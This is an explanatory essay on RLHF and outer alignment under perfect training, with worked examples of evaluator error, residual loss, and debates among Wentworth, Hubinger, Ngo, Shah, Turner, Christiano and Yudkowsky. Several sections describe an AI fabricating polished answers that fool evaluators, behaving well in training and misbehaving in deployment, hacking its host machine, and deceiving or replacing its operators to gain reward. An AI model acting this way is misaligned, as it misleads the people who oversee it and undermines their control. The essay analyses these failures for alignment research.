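# Outer alignment failures under perfect training: what goes wrong when only the evaluator is fallible

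## Learning from human judgement: the basic setup

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. A person compares samples of the system's behaviour and marks which are better, and training then adjusts the system to produce more of what the person preferred. Developers use RLHF when nobody can write down a formula for what they want, such as a helpful answer or a tactful letter. The evaluator is the source of the judgements used in training, and can be a person, a group of people or an automatic mechanism.

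Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) raises a problem for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. Training favours whatever scores best with the evaluator, and evaluators make mistakes. A training objective is outer aligned if whatever scores best on it is also what people want. Trained systems can also fail for other reasons, such as too little data or use in unfamiliar conditions. To isolate the harm a fallible evaluator would still do, we can assume unlimited feedback, perfect optimisation and use in exactly the same situations as in training.

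### States, policies and returns

In reinforcement learning, a system acts step by step and receives a number, the reward, that grades the current situation. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces the vocabulary with the example of a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F.

The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the room's temperature, say 65°F. An *action* is what the system does in that state, here turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A *policy*, written π, is a rule for what the system does in each state, for example "heater on below 70°F, off otherwise". A policy can also be random, in which case it gives each available action a probability.

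Suppose the thermostat follows that rule on a cold evening and the readings are 65, 67, 69 and 71. This sequence of states is a *trajectory*. The letter s will stand for a whole trajectory, and s₀, s₁ and so on for the states along it. The *return* of the trajectory is its total reward:

G(s) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … + γᵀR(s_T)

Here R(s₀) is the reward in the first state, T is the number of the last step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the evening's return is 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. With γ = 0.9, it is 0.81 + 0.73 = 1.54. The examples below use γ = 1.

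One policy can lead to many trajectories, because the environment is partly random. Suppose that on one evening in five somebody leaves a window open, the room never gets past 67°F, and the return is 0 instead of 2. The *expected return* of the policy is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6. In general, the expected return J(π) is the average of G(s) over all trajectories, weighted by the probability of each trajectory given the policy and the environment. When the rewards express the standard people care about, J(π) is the policy's true value. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher true value, and there may be several optimal policies.

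The same setup applies to a chat assistant in a simpler form. In Lambert's account, the user's prompt is the state and the complete response is a single action. The trajectory usually ends there, with one reward for the whole response and no discounting. Conversations with several turns need longer trajectories.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Someone could simply write down the reward for the thermostat, but the modern form of RLHF comes from work on tasks where that fails. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer would have to compute the reward from the robot's sensors, and a simple approximation will often favour behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what anyone wanted. RLHF only requires people to recognise a clean table when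 they see one, which they can do.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the procedure into feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation.

In the first stage, the evaluator compares trajectories. Christiano and colleagues let a policy act in simulated robotics tasks and Atari games and showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. The evaluator picked the better clip, called the two equally good, or said they could not be compared, in which case the researchers excluded the pair from the data. A typical judgement took three to five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than numerical scores because people found it much easier to be consistent with comparisons.

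The second stage fits a reward model, a learned function that predicts the evaluator's judgements and supplies reward during training. The reward model scores each moment of a clip, and these scores are added to give the clip's total. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), converts the first clip's total minus the second's into the probability that the evaluator chooses the first. A difference of zero gives 0.5, a large positive difference gives a probability close to 1, and a large negative difference gives one close to 0. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. When the evaluator chose a clip with total r₁ over a clip with total r₂, the penalty is −log σ(r₁ − r₂). This penalty is 0.13 if the chosen clip's total is two points higher than the other's, and 2.13 if it is two points lower.

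In the third stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the predicted reward. This saves human time because no person takes part in the step. Reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that the reward model cut the required human interaction by a factor of about a thousand. With 700 comparisons from people, their policies nearly matched policies trained on the real reward across a set of simulated robotics tasks. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

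The stages normally run in a loop, because a better policy produces behaviour that the evaluator has not judged before. When the same researchers collected all their comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the resulting policy sometimes avoided losing points without scoring any, and repeated the same volley indefinitely.

The recipe OpenAI used to train InstructGPT in 2022 became standard for language models. According to Lambert, the developers first taught the model to answer questions using about 10,000 examples, then fitted a reward model to comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, and finally optimised the policy on 31,000 prompts. This kind of training usually penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point. In 2026, RLHF is one part of a longer process. Much of the newer training uses rewards that a program can verify,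 such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, while RLHF covers style and preference, for which no such check exists.

### How the evaluator chooses

Theoretical work needs an explicit model of the evaluator. The usual one assumes that the evaluator cares about return and picks the better of two trajectories most of the time, with more errors when the two are close:

P(s preferred to s′) = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′)))

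This is the Boltzmann choice model, and an evaluator who fits it is "Boltzmann-rational". The positive number β measures how reliably the evaluator picks the better option. Take the two evenings from before, one with return 2 and one with return 0, and set β = 1. The evaluator prefers the warm evening with probability σ(2) = 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88, and so gets it wrong about one time in eight. If the returns differ by only 1, the probability falls to 0.73. With the original returns, a very careful evaluator with β = 3 would choose the warm evening more than 99 per cent of the time, and one with β near zero would choose almost at random. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, which estimate the chance that one player beats another from the gap between their ratings.

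The model optimistically assumes that the evaluator's mistakes are random rather than systematic, which matters a great deal later. For any pair of trajectories, the evaluator prefers the one with the higher return more than half the time, so enough repeated comparisons will always reveal which one that is.

Real people's choices are less regular than the basic model assumes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10 per cent chance that the evaluator answers at random, which means that even a vastly better clip is chosen only 95 per cent of the time. People also may not judge a clip by its summed reward. As *SP3O* (2026) recounts, Knox and colleagues objected that someone may prefer one of two clips with equal totals because it ends in a better position. A single score can represent a person's preferences only under certain conditions, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* regards as almost entirely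 unmet because preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, accept that real evaluators are not Boltzmann-rational, but use the model because it is optimistic. They expect problems that arise even with a Boltzmann-rational evaluator to be at least as bad with a real one. This seems a reasonable way to study failures, though it would be a poor way to argue that a system is safe.

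### What unlimited comparisons reveal

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines how much unlimited data can reveal about a reward function. Lang and colleagues restate its reassuring result for comparisons: if the evaluator sees every trajectory in full and chooses by the Boltzmann formula, the choice probabilities determine the return function up to an additive constant.

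The reason fits in two lines. With unlimited data every pair comes up again and again, so the frequency of each choice settles at its exact probability P. The sigmoid can then be inverted:

P = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′)))

G(s) − G(s′) = (1/β) log(P/(1 − P))

Each choice probability therefore determines a difference in returns. Suppose β = 1 and the evaluator prefers trajectory A to trajectory C 88 per cent of the time, and B to C 73 per cent of the time. Then A's return is 2 higher than C's, and B's is 1 higher. Comparing every trajectory with C in this way determines every return relative to C's, but no comparison can determine C's own return. The returns of A, B and C could equally be 2, 1 and 0 or 102, 101 and 100.

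The missing constant doesn't affect which policy is best. Adding 100 to every return adds 100 to every policy's expected return, so the ranking stays the same. Comparisons from this idealised evaluator are therefore enough to determine the optimal policy. This holds even if β is unknown, because a wrong value of β only multiplies all the differences between returns by the same positive factor.

The result depends on the evaluator making mistakes. An evaluator who always chose the better trajectory would reveal that A beats B and B beats C, but not by how much. Suppose one policy always leads to B, and another leads to A half the time and to C the other half. If the returns of A, B and C are 10, 1 and 0, the second policy is better, with an expected return of 5 against 1. If they are 1.5, 1 and 0, the first policy is better, with 1 against 0.75. A perfect evaluator would rank the trajectories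 the same way in both cases, but a Boltzmann evaluator would make mistakes at different rates, which makes it possible to tell the cases apart. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result depends heavily on this exact pattern of errors and on the assumption of infinite data.

The theorem fixes returns but not the reward at each step. A designer could add a bonus for entering some state and subtract the same amount, adjusted for discounting, for leaving it. Individual rewards would change but the totals would not, so comparisons of complete trajectories could never reveal the difference. This is called potential shaping, and it does not change the optimal policies.

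### Where training can go wrong

Actual training departs from this ideal in four places. Casper and colleagues sort the known problems of RLHF by whether they arise in the feedback, the reward model or the policy. The same cause can produce problems at more than one of these stages, and a system's bad behaviour may have several causes at once.

Tens of thousands of comparisons cover only a tiny fraction of possible conversations, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest.

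Optimisation is also imperfect. Practical reinforcement learning algorithms are not guaranteed to find the best policy, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model is designed to restrain the search.

The situation may also change after training. Skalse and colleagues mention robots whose developers learn a reward in simulation and then use it in a real environment that behaves slightly differently. Researchers call this kind of difference between training and use a distribution shift.

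The fourth place is the objective itself. The behaviour that earns the highest reward may not be the behaviour people want, for instance because the evaluator saw only part of what happened. In that case, searching more thoroughly for the highest reward does not help.

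## What is left when data, optimisation and deployment are perfect

We can study the objective alone only if the assumptions about data, optimisation and deployment are exact, because looser assumptions allow failures unrelated to the evaluator.

### The three assumptions

Suppose a museum trains an assistant to answer visitors' questions about local history. The evaluator is a staff member who knows the subject fairly well but has no time to look up every claim.

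The first assumption is that situations occur with the same probabilities in training and deployment. Each question must be as likely in one as in the other. In a task with several steps, the starting states must have the same probabilities and the environment must respond to each action in the same way. A given policy then produces each trajectory with the same probability in training and deployment, so its true value is the same in both.

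This fixes the questions but not the answers. If D(x) is the probability of question x, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy answers it with y, then the pair comes up with probability

P(x, y) = D(x) π(y | x)

Training changes π and therefore which pairs come up, even though D stays the same. An invented anecdote might appear in 2 per cent of answers at the start of training and in nearly all of them at the end. In a conversation the effect goes further, because each answer influences what the visitor asks next.

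The second assumption, unlimited feedback, must therefore cover more than the answers the assistant gives today. The evaluator must compare every pair of possible trajectories an unlimited number of times. Lang and colleagues count a trajectory as possible if a policy that gives every action some chance in every state could produce it.

With infinite comparisons, the choice probabilities determine how much better one trajectory looks to the evaluator than another. The *judged value* of a policy, J_obs(π), is its expected return as it appears to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues proved that, when the same events always look the same to the evaluator, a policy that maximises J_obs is optimal according to RLHF. The reward model in this result perfectly predicts the evaluator's judgements, including the mistaken ones.

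The third assumption is perfect optimisation. Training must end with a policy π_obs such that J_obs(π_obs) ≥ J_obs(π) for every policy π. The system must be able to represent this policy, the search must find it, and no penalty may limit the search.

### Splitting the loss in two

Suppose the museum's assistant can follow one of two policies. The candid policy gives the facts and admits when the records are unclear. The polished policy always tells a complete story and invents whatever is missing. The candid policy has a true value of 10, but the evaluator finds its admissions slightly disappointing and scores it 9. The polished policy has a true value of 6, but the evaluator, who can't spot the inventions, scores it 12.

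Let π* be a policy with the highest true value and π̂ the policy that training actually produces. The museum misses out on J(π*) − J(π̂). Subtracting J(π_obs) and adding it back changes nothing:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − J(π_obs)] + [J(π_obs) − J(π̂)]

The term J(π*) − J(π_obs) is the *residual loss*, the true value lost by a policy that maximises judged value perfectly. It cannot be negative, since no policy has a higher true value than π*. The term J(π_obs) − J(π̂) is the effect of imperfect training. Under the three assumptions, π̂ is π_obs, so this effect is zero and only the residual loss remains. In the museum example, π* is the candid policy, π_obs is the polished one, and the residual loss is 10 − 6 = 4.

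The cause is *evaluator error*, the difference between judged and true value:

e(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

Here e is −1 for the candid policy and +6 for the polished one. Evaluator error doesn't always cause a loss. If the evaluator overrated both policies by 6, the candid policy would score higher.

The effect of imperfect training can be negative. Suppose training stops early, with an assistant that answers half of all questions candidly and half in the polished way. Its judged value is 10.5, short of the possible 12, but its true value is 8. The split is then

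10 − 8 = [10 − 6] + [6 − 8] = 4 − 2

Perfect training would have made this assistant worse by 2. But weak optimisation can also produce an assistant that the evaluator rates poorly and that is in fact bad. Better optimisation reliably raises judged value, but it raises true value only where the two increase together. How close real training comes to π_obs is a separate, empirical question.

### Failures that the assumptions rule out

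Several other failures look similar from the outside, including errors in the reward model. Suppose the search finds answers that are just a long string of dates. Nobody has judged such an answer before, and the reward model has learned that popular answers contain dates, so it predicts a very high score. The table shows the three ways of answering on a common scale.

| Way of answering | True value | Judged value | Reward model's prediction |
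|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Polished | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| String of dates | 0 | 0 | 15 |

If Ĵ(π) is the value that the reward model predicts, the total error has two parts:

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = [Ĵ(π) − J_obs(π)] + [J_obs(π) − J(π)]

Reward-model error is the difference between the reward model's prediction and the evaluator's judgement, and evaluator error is the difference between that judgement and the truth. A developer can tell these apart by showing the suspicious answer to the evaluator. The evaluator will reject the string of dates at once, and refitting the reward model on that judgement removes the problem. But the evaluator will approve the polished answer again, so fresh labels only repeat the mistake. In practice, a fresh label can also come too late if the first instance of a new behaviour does irreversible damage. Unlimited feedback on every possible output avoids this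 by supplying the label in advance.

Perfect data, optimisation and deployment also rule out *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. Adam Shimi gave an example in the discussion under John Wentworth's essay *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020). A system is rewarded for reaching the exit of a maze, and in every training maze the exit door is red. It may learn to head for red objects, and then fail in a maze with a blue door. When the system meets the same situations in training as in use, blue doors are equally common in both. If one maze in a thousand has a blue door, a policy that walks past it loses some reward and is not optimal.

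The assumptions also exclude a system that behaves well in training and waits for deployment to misbehave. A policy gives the same probabilities to its actions whenever it receives the same input, so if nothing in the input distinguishes training from deployment, the system is as likely to misbehave in one as in the other. It could misbehave at random, say once in a million cases, but it would do so in training too, and an evaluator who noticed would lower its judged value. Even a tiny difference between training and deployment inputs makes the excluded system possible again. One participant in the same discussion imagined adding a 0 to every training input and a 1 to every deployment input, which replaces the instruction to be aligned with "Be aligned during training."

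Another participant objected that a system could return the correct answer to every input while its computation hacked the machine it was running on. The usual reply is to count such side effects as part of the output. Unlimited feedback must then cover them too, which shows how strong that assumption is. A system that misbehaves in both training and deployment, with the evaluator's approval, satisfies all three assumptions.

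### What counts as outer misalignment

Researchers have disagreed about whether outer alignment covers only this last kind of failure. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the distinction between outer and inner alignment for mesa-optimisers, which are learned systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. It defined outer alignment as a match between the training objective and the programmers' intentions, and inner alignment as a match between the system's learned objective and the training objective. Hubinger and others later applied the terms to systems that may not search for anything, and their definitions diverged.

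Wentworth argued that outer alignment and full optimisation together guarantee good behaviour, whatever goes on inside the system. If a system behaves badly in use, either its policy was not optimal for the training objective, so optimisation was incomplete, or the policy was optimal and the objective itself was wrong.

Wentworth illustrates this with human evolution, treated as training for reproductive success. Birth control pills did not exist in the ancestral environment, so a willingness to use them did not reduce our ancestors' reproductive success. Even perfect optimisation for that environment could have produced this willingness, which makes it an outer alignment failure. Masturbation, however, was possible in that environment and presumably wasted a little effort. Perfect optimisation would probably have removed it, so Wentworth attributes it to an imperfect optimiser.

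Richard Ngo mainly objected that this makes almost every failure an outer alignment failure. Training environments never match the real world exactly, so nearly any mistake after deployment would count as a fault in the objective. Ngo wanted the term to cover only the choice of objective function. On this view, bad behaviour is an outer failure if it would have scored highly under the training reward or a natural extension of it. A mistake caused only by unfamiliar conditions is a robustness problem. Wentworth accepted the separation and restated the argument with three conditions: outer alignment, no generalisation error and full optimisation.

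Evan Hubinger also rejected the broad reading, but for a different reason. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Hubinger calls an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is trying to do what people want. The infinite data include everything the system will meet in use, so a deceptive system must misbehave on some of them and is not optimal. Hubinger therefore never counts deception as an outer failure, whereas Wentworth does whenever the deceptive policy is optimal in training.

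Wentworth replied that how often each case occurs also matters. For example, a system that looks for cancer in medical scans will see some ambiguous images. If 40 per cent of patients with a certain image have cancer in the training data, "no cancer" is the better answer, but "cancer" is better if the figure is 60 per cent among the patients the system later sees. Including every image in the training data therefore doesn't settle which answer is optimal. Hubinger's solution for reinforcement learning was to define the optimum by the environment in which the system will operate.

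Ngo also objected that if "infinite data" means only the inputs a system actually receives, the data is finite and the system could score perfectly by memorising the answers. If it means every input the system could ever receive, the definition depends on events that never happen. Hubinger preferred the narrower reading and conceded that the concept starts to break down where the reward function has no clear meaning. The choice of definition can affect which tasks count as outer aligned. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* argues that many prediction tasks are, but a commenter replied that it gets this result by changing the definition of the optimum.

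Rohin Shah preferred to divide the problem by where the behaviour occurs. In one version, outer alignment means good behaviour on the training distribution, and inner alignment or robustness means no catastrophic behaviour in deployment. Anyone can check the outer condition by observing the system in training. Shah supported this division with a grid world whose training maps contain no lava and whose reward function mistakenly gives 100 points for stepping in it. If we apply Hubinger's scheme to the training data alone, both of its conditions hold, because the reward encourages good behaviour on those maps and a system that later walks into lava is faithfully following the reward. Under Shah's division, that system fails the deployment condition.

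Most of this dispute disappears when the training and deployment distributions are identical. All four would then call it an outer failure if the policy that scores best is bad. *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* sensibly concludes that, in general, people should decide and state how they divide responsibility between the reward function and the training process.

Even with identical situations, Hubinger and Shimi disagree about what outer alignment requires. Hubinger requires every optimal policy to be good, while Shimi requires only that some optimal policy be good, since an objective with no bad optimum seems practically impossible to find. Suppose two optimal policies both have a judged value of 12, but one has a true value of 10 and the other of 3. The objective meets Shimi's condition but not Hubinger's. If 10 is the best true value available, the residual loss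 is either 0 or 7, depending on which policy training happens to select, because the two are judged equal. A guarantee therefore needs Hubinger's stricter condition, and "outer aligned" has that sense here.

### Does the objective have to be right at all?

Alex Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022) objects to the whole approach, arguing that developers don't need an objective that is safe to maximise. Reward changes the computations inside a network much as a chisel shapes a statue, and a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't value lifted paws for their own sake and wouldn't want the dog to maximise them.

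Turner thinks the danger comes from building a system that cares about evaluations. A system that wants its plans to look like they will produce diamonds has a reason to search for plans that fool the grader, while a system that wants diamonds doesn't. Turner is 95 per cent confident that any such grader will give high scores to some plans that have nothing to do with its purpose. People are a precedent for a system that cares about something other than evaluations. They learned their values through reward, yet a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not maximising reward.

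In the split above, Turner hopes that imperfect training has a large negative effect, meaning that the policy π̂ has a much higher true value than π_obs. The equation allows this, so the residual loss still describes perfect training, but Turner's objection does challenge the plan of making π̂ as close to π_obs as possible. The weakness of Turner's alternative is that nobody can yet reliably predict which values a given series of rewards will produce, and Turner doubts that a precise theory will arrive in time. Paul Christiano, lead author on the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, pointed out that the plan Turner criticises doesn't need a perfect grader. It only needs the system to be unable to predict, in the situations it can reach, where the reward departs from what people want.

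Turner's criticism of "infinite data" applies to the second assumption. In reinforcement learning, the policy helps to determine what data it receives, just as someone who has sworn never to visit a dentist will never learn from the experience of visiting one. We could require the system to try every action in every state, but in the real world it can't undo one attempt and start the next from the same point. Unlimited feedback is therefore something no actual training process could supply, although the idea is coherent in a mathematical model.

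### Low stakes and continual retraining

Christiano proposed a more realistic way to isolate the objective by considering settings with *low stakes*. In these settings, people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about how the system behaves on average over a long period. If the situation changes after training, the system performs badly until the developers retrain it on the new cases, but its mistakes in the meantime do little harm.

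In the formal version, a system makes T decisions, with outputs y₁ to y_T. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system gives output y at step t and behaves in an aligned way from then on. ρ is the most that any single decision can change this utility, and the latency k is the number of steps before the developers can retrain on a decision. The aim is for total utility to fall short of what an aligned system would achieve by at most O(ρk√T).

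If that constant, ρ and k all equal 1, the permitted shortfall is 100 after 10,000 decisions, or 0.01 per decision, and 1,000 after a million, or 0.001 per decision. The average shortfall from adapting therefore shrinks towards zero. But if retraining takes 100 steps, the permitted shortfall after 10,000 decisions is 10,000, which is the most the system could lose, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The same is true if one decision can destroy everything, because ρ is then enormous.

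Christiano's argument that a good objective is enough begins by adding up the damage one decision at a time. Let y*_t be the output of an aligned system at step t. Because U_t assumes aligned behaviour after step t, the utility after the actual decision at one step equals the utility of an aligned decision at the next: U_t(y_t) = U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}). The intermediate terms cancel, and the total shortfall is

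U₁(y*₁) − U_T(y_T) = Σ_t [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)]

The sum is the performance gap between the system and an aligned one, the quantity studied in online learning theory. If the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, so every downhill path leads to the lowest point), standard gradient descent keeps this sum within a multiple of √T of the best fixed model's, even if the cases keep changing.

Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the proof does not apply to them. Suppose the loss has two valleys, and the network settles in the higher one, where the loss per decision is 0.5 greater than in the lower one. After 10,000 decisions the excess loss is 5,000, and further small adjustments may not reduce it. Christiano offers a weaker argument instead. A poor search harms aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment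 method must also explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. This is reasonable as a research strategy, but it assumes the most important part of the answer. Christiano also says that the experiments he knows of broadly fit the theory, and that contrary evidence would change his mind.

The argument assumes that the developers can calculate U_t exactly, so it does not cover a fallible evaluator. Suppose the evaluator's mistakes favour decisions that each lose 0.1 units of utility. Retraining reinforces those decisions, and the total loss is 1,000 after 10,000 decisions and 100,000 after a million. The loss grows in proportion to T, so it eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √T. Continual retraining can correct for a changed situation, but not for an objective that was wrong from the start. Christiano acknowledges that utilities cannot be calculated exactly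 and proposes to match an aligned system only in expectation, given what is known. He also warns that disaster is possible even when each decision has low stakes, because a world can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that nobody understands.

The low-stakes setting still has an advantage over the inner–outer split. As *The alignment problems* observes, low-stakes and high-stakes alignment each add an assumption to the original problem, and solving both would point towards a solution to the whole problem. According to the post, the inner–outer split is too vague to offer this.

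### The claim that perfect maximisation is fatal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a much stronger claim in 2022. His *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, states that a system that perfectly learned and maximised the rewards assigned by its human operators would kill them. On this account, the danger lies in what human judgement rewards, so perfect optimisation would not remove it.

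The argument assumes that people's errors are systematic enough to predict, so the best model of an evaluator's answers includes the evaluator's mistakes. A system that learns from those answers learns to expect higher scores in the cases where people go wrong. This supports the claim that some loss remains even when training is perfect, but it doesn't show that the loss would be deadly. The premise also holds when an evaluator loses only a little true value by preferring polished answers.

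The conclusion that the outcome is fatal requires further premises. One, which Yudkowsky argues for elsewhere in the same list, is that some outputs earn a high reward by deceiving the operators, corrupting them, or replacing them with something else that issues the reward. The system must also be capable enough to find and carry out such a plan, and the plan must score higher than every harmless alternative.

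Whether an evaluator's systematic errors lead the system to choose a lethal plan depends on what the system is maximising. If reward means the number that arrives in a computer, the system could maximise it by seizing the computer. Here, though, the system maximises judged value, which is how good a trajectory looks to the evaluator. An evaluator who could see that a plan ended in murder would give it a very low score, so a lethal plan can win only if the evaluator doesn't see or doesn't understand how it ends. This is a serious possibility with a powerful system, but systematic errors alone don't show that it would happen.

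The claim also makes the three assumptions harder to satisfy. Identical situations would require the system to have the same lethal options in training as in use, and unlimited feedback would require somebody to survive and judge the results. According to MIRI's list, developers cannot train a real system by letting it try deadly actions and penalising the ones that kill people, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over.

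## How evaluator error changes which policy is optimal

A policy that maximises judged value, π_obs, scores at least as high with the evaluator as the truly best policy, π*. This limits how much true value perfect training can lose. Judged value is true value plus evaluator error, so

J(π_obs) + e(π_obs) ≥ J(π*) + e(π*)

Rearranging gives

J(π*) − J(π_obs) ≤ e(π_obs) − e(π*)

The left side is the residual loss. The right side is how much more the evaluator errs in favour of π_obs than in favour of π*. A worse policy can therefore win only if the evaluator's errors favour it by at least the residual loss. In the museum example, the polished policy is worse by 4, but the evaluator overrates it by 6 and underrates the candid policy by 1, so the inequality is 4 ≤ 7. The difference of 3 is the margin by which the polished policy outscores the candid one, 12 to 9. If the evaluator had overrated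 the polished policy by only 2, it would have scored 8 and lost.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states this inequality as a proposition and credits Lang and colleagues, whose proof about evaluators with a limited view contains the same rearrangement. The inequality holds whatever causes the errors.

Only the difference between the evaluator's errors about the winning policy and the best policy matters, so its error about the winning policy alone tells us little. Lang and colleagues show this with small constructed cases. In one, the evaluator cannot tell an excellent action from a disastrous one. Suppose these are worth 10 and −20, and the evaluator, thinking both equally likely, scores the excellent action at −5. A decent action worth 6, which the evaluator confuses with one worth 4, scores 5 and wins. The evaluator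 underrates this action, but it is still worth 4 less than the excellent one. In another case, the evaluator overrates the winning action, but that action is still the best available.

### Errors that do no harm

A constant error causes no loss, because it cancels out of the right side of the inequality. An evaluator who doubles every value also causes no loss, because the policies stay in the same order even though the errors differ between them.

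However, the distortion must stretch the whole scale evenly to guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. An evaluator who sees little difference between good and excellent might score the earlier trajectories, with returns of 10, 1 and 0, as 1.5, 1 and 0. The ranking is correct, but a policy that always returns 1 now scores higher than one with an even chance of returning 10 or 0. If those are the only two policies, training selects the first and gets an expected return of 1 instead of 5, losing four fifths of the available value.

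Random mistakes in single judgements cancel out if they are independent and the feedback is unlimited. If judgements scatter around an output's true value with a standard deviation of 5, the average of n judgements is typically off by 5/√n, which is 0.5 after 100 judgements and 0.05 after 10,000. Each output must be judged many times, because a search for the highest score tends to select outputs whose scores were raised by error. Suppose the evaluator judges 1,000 equally good outputs once each, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The highest score will exceed the true value by about 3.2 on average. If the evaluator instead averages 10,000 judgements of each output, the excess falls to about 0.03.

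Averaging evaluators' judgements removes only the mistakes that vary from one judgement to the next. If every evaluator believes the same historical myth, ten thousand of them will overrate an answer that repeats it as much as one would.

Random noise can also cause systematic error if the reward model assumes the wrong kind of noise. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) allowed for an evaluator who answers at random 10 per cent of the time. A reward model that leaves this out and uses the plain Boltzmann formula with β = 1 converts a true difference of 10 into 2.9 and a true difference of 1 into 0.9. Large differences shrink far more than small ones, as they do for the evaluator who sees little difference between good and excellent. More data will not correct this error.

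### Limits on the largest error and on the average error

If the evaluator scores every policy within ε of its true value, then e(π_obs) is at most ε and e(π*) is at least −ε, so the residual loss is at most 2ε. The loss can reach this limit. With ε = 1, policies worth 10 and 8 can both score 9, and training may then select the worse one, for a loss of 2.

In long tasks, small errors at each step can add up to a large ε. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves the corresponding bound for per-step rewards. If the reward at each step of an H-step task is wrong by at most c, then a policy change that appears to improve the total reward by m truly improves it by at least m − 2Hc. With an error of 0.01 per step over 1,000 steps, a change that looks like an improvement could therefore lower the true total reward by up to 20.

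It is hard to establish a limit on error that holds for every policy. People usually measure accuracy on a sample, which gives only an average. Lang and colleagues prove such a limit for designers who correct for the evaluator's limited view but get the correction slightly wrong. Their proof assumes that a perfect correction would have revealed the true returns.

An evaluator with a small average error can still make the worst policy optimal. Suppose an assistant can give 1,000 different outputs, with true values spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the evaluator scores all of them correctly except the worst, which is worth 0 but gets a score of 11. The average error is 11/1,000 = 0.011, and the correlation between judged and true value is 0.99. Perfect training then produces an assistant that gives the worst output every time, and the loss is 10, the largest possible. With a million outputs and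 one such mistake, the average error falls to 0.000011, but the loss is still 10.

The average over all outputs gives the overrated one a weight of one in a thousand, but the trained policy π_obs always produces that output, so the average error over what it produces is 11. Conversely, an evaluator who scored the best output correctly and all the others at 0 would have an average error of about 5, and perfect training would still find the best output.

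Real training may never find a rare overrated output. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied policy-gradient training, which adjusts a policy in small steps towards higher expected reward. They proved, for a simple class of policies, that wrong rewards on outputs the initial policy rarely gives have little effect on the result, even if training calculates every step exactly. But this protection weakens exponentially as training goes on, and perfect optimisation removes it altogether. For example, suppose the reward errors are at most 1, the vectors describing the outputs have length at most 1, and the policy must stay within 0.05 of the correctly trained one in total variation distance. The theorem then requires the affected outputs to start with a combined probability below about 1 in 220,000 for one unit of training time, and below about 1 in 5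 billion for two.

### How much disagreement a catastrophe requires

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how closely an agent's values must match people's to rule out the worst outcome. In its finite model, a function f gives each state of the world its value to people, from 0 to 1, and an agent maximises another function, g. The developers can guarantee only that f and g disagree on at most a fraction β of the states. The same mathematics applies to a fallible evaluator if f is the true value and g is the value the evaluator assigns.

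An optimiser in this model shifts probability towards the states where g is highest, and as its power grows without limit, all the probability ends up on those states. Cross and colleagues call g catastrophic if every optimiser, from every starting distribution, ends at the lowest value of f. In their example, an agent sets the switches at a railway junction for two approaching trains. People want both trains to go straight, since turning slows them down, and the trains crash if both turn.

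| Outcome | Value to people | Catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The two functions disagree on one state in four, and an agent that maximises the proxy causes the crash.

Suppose that the states differ in value and none has the maximum value of 1. Cross and colleagues proved that a catastrophic proxy then exists exactly when β is at least 1/N, where N is the number of states. If β is below 1/N, the guarantee permits no disagreement, so g must equal f everywhere and maximising g is safe. Otherwise, g can differ from f on a single state, so it can rate the worst state at 1 and agree with f everywhere else. No other state reaches 1, so every optimiser ends at the worst one. Each extra switch doubles the number of states, so a junction with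 20 switches has about a million, and the guarantee would have to rule out disagreement on every one to make maximising g safe.

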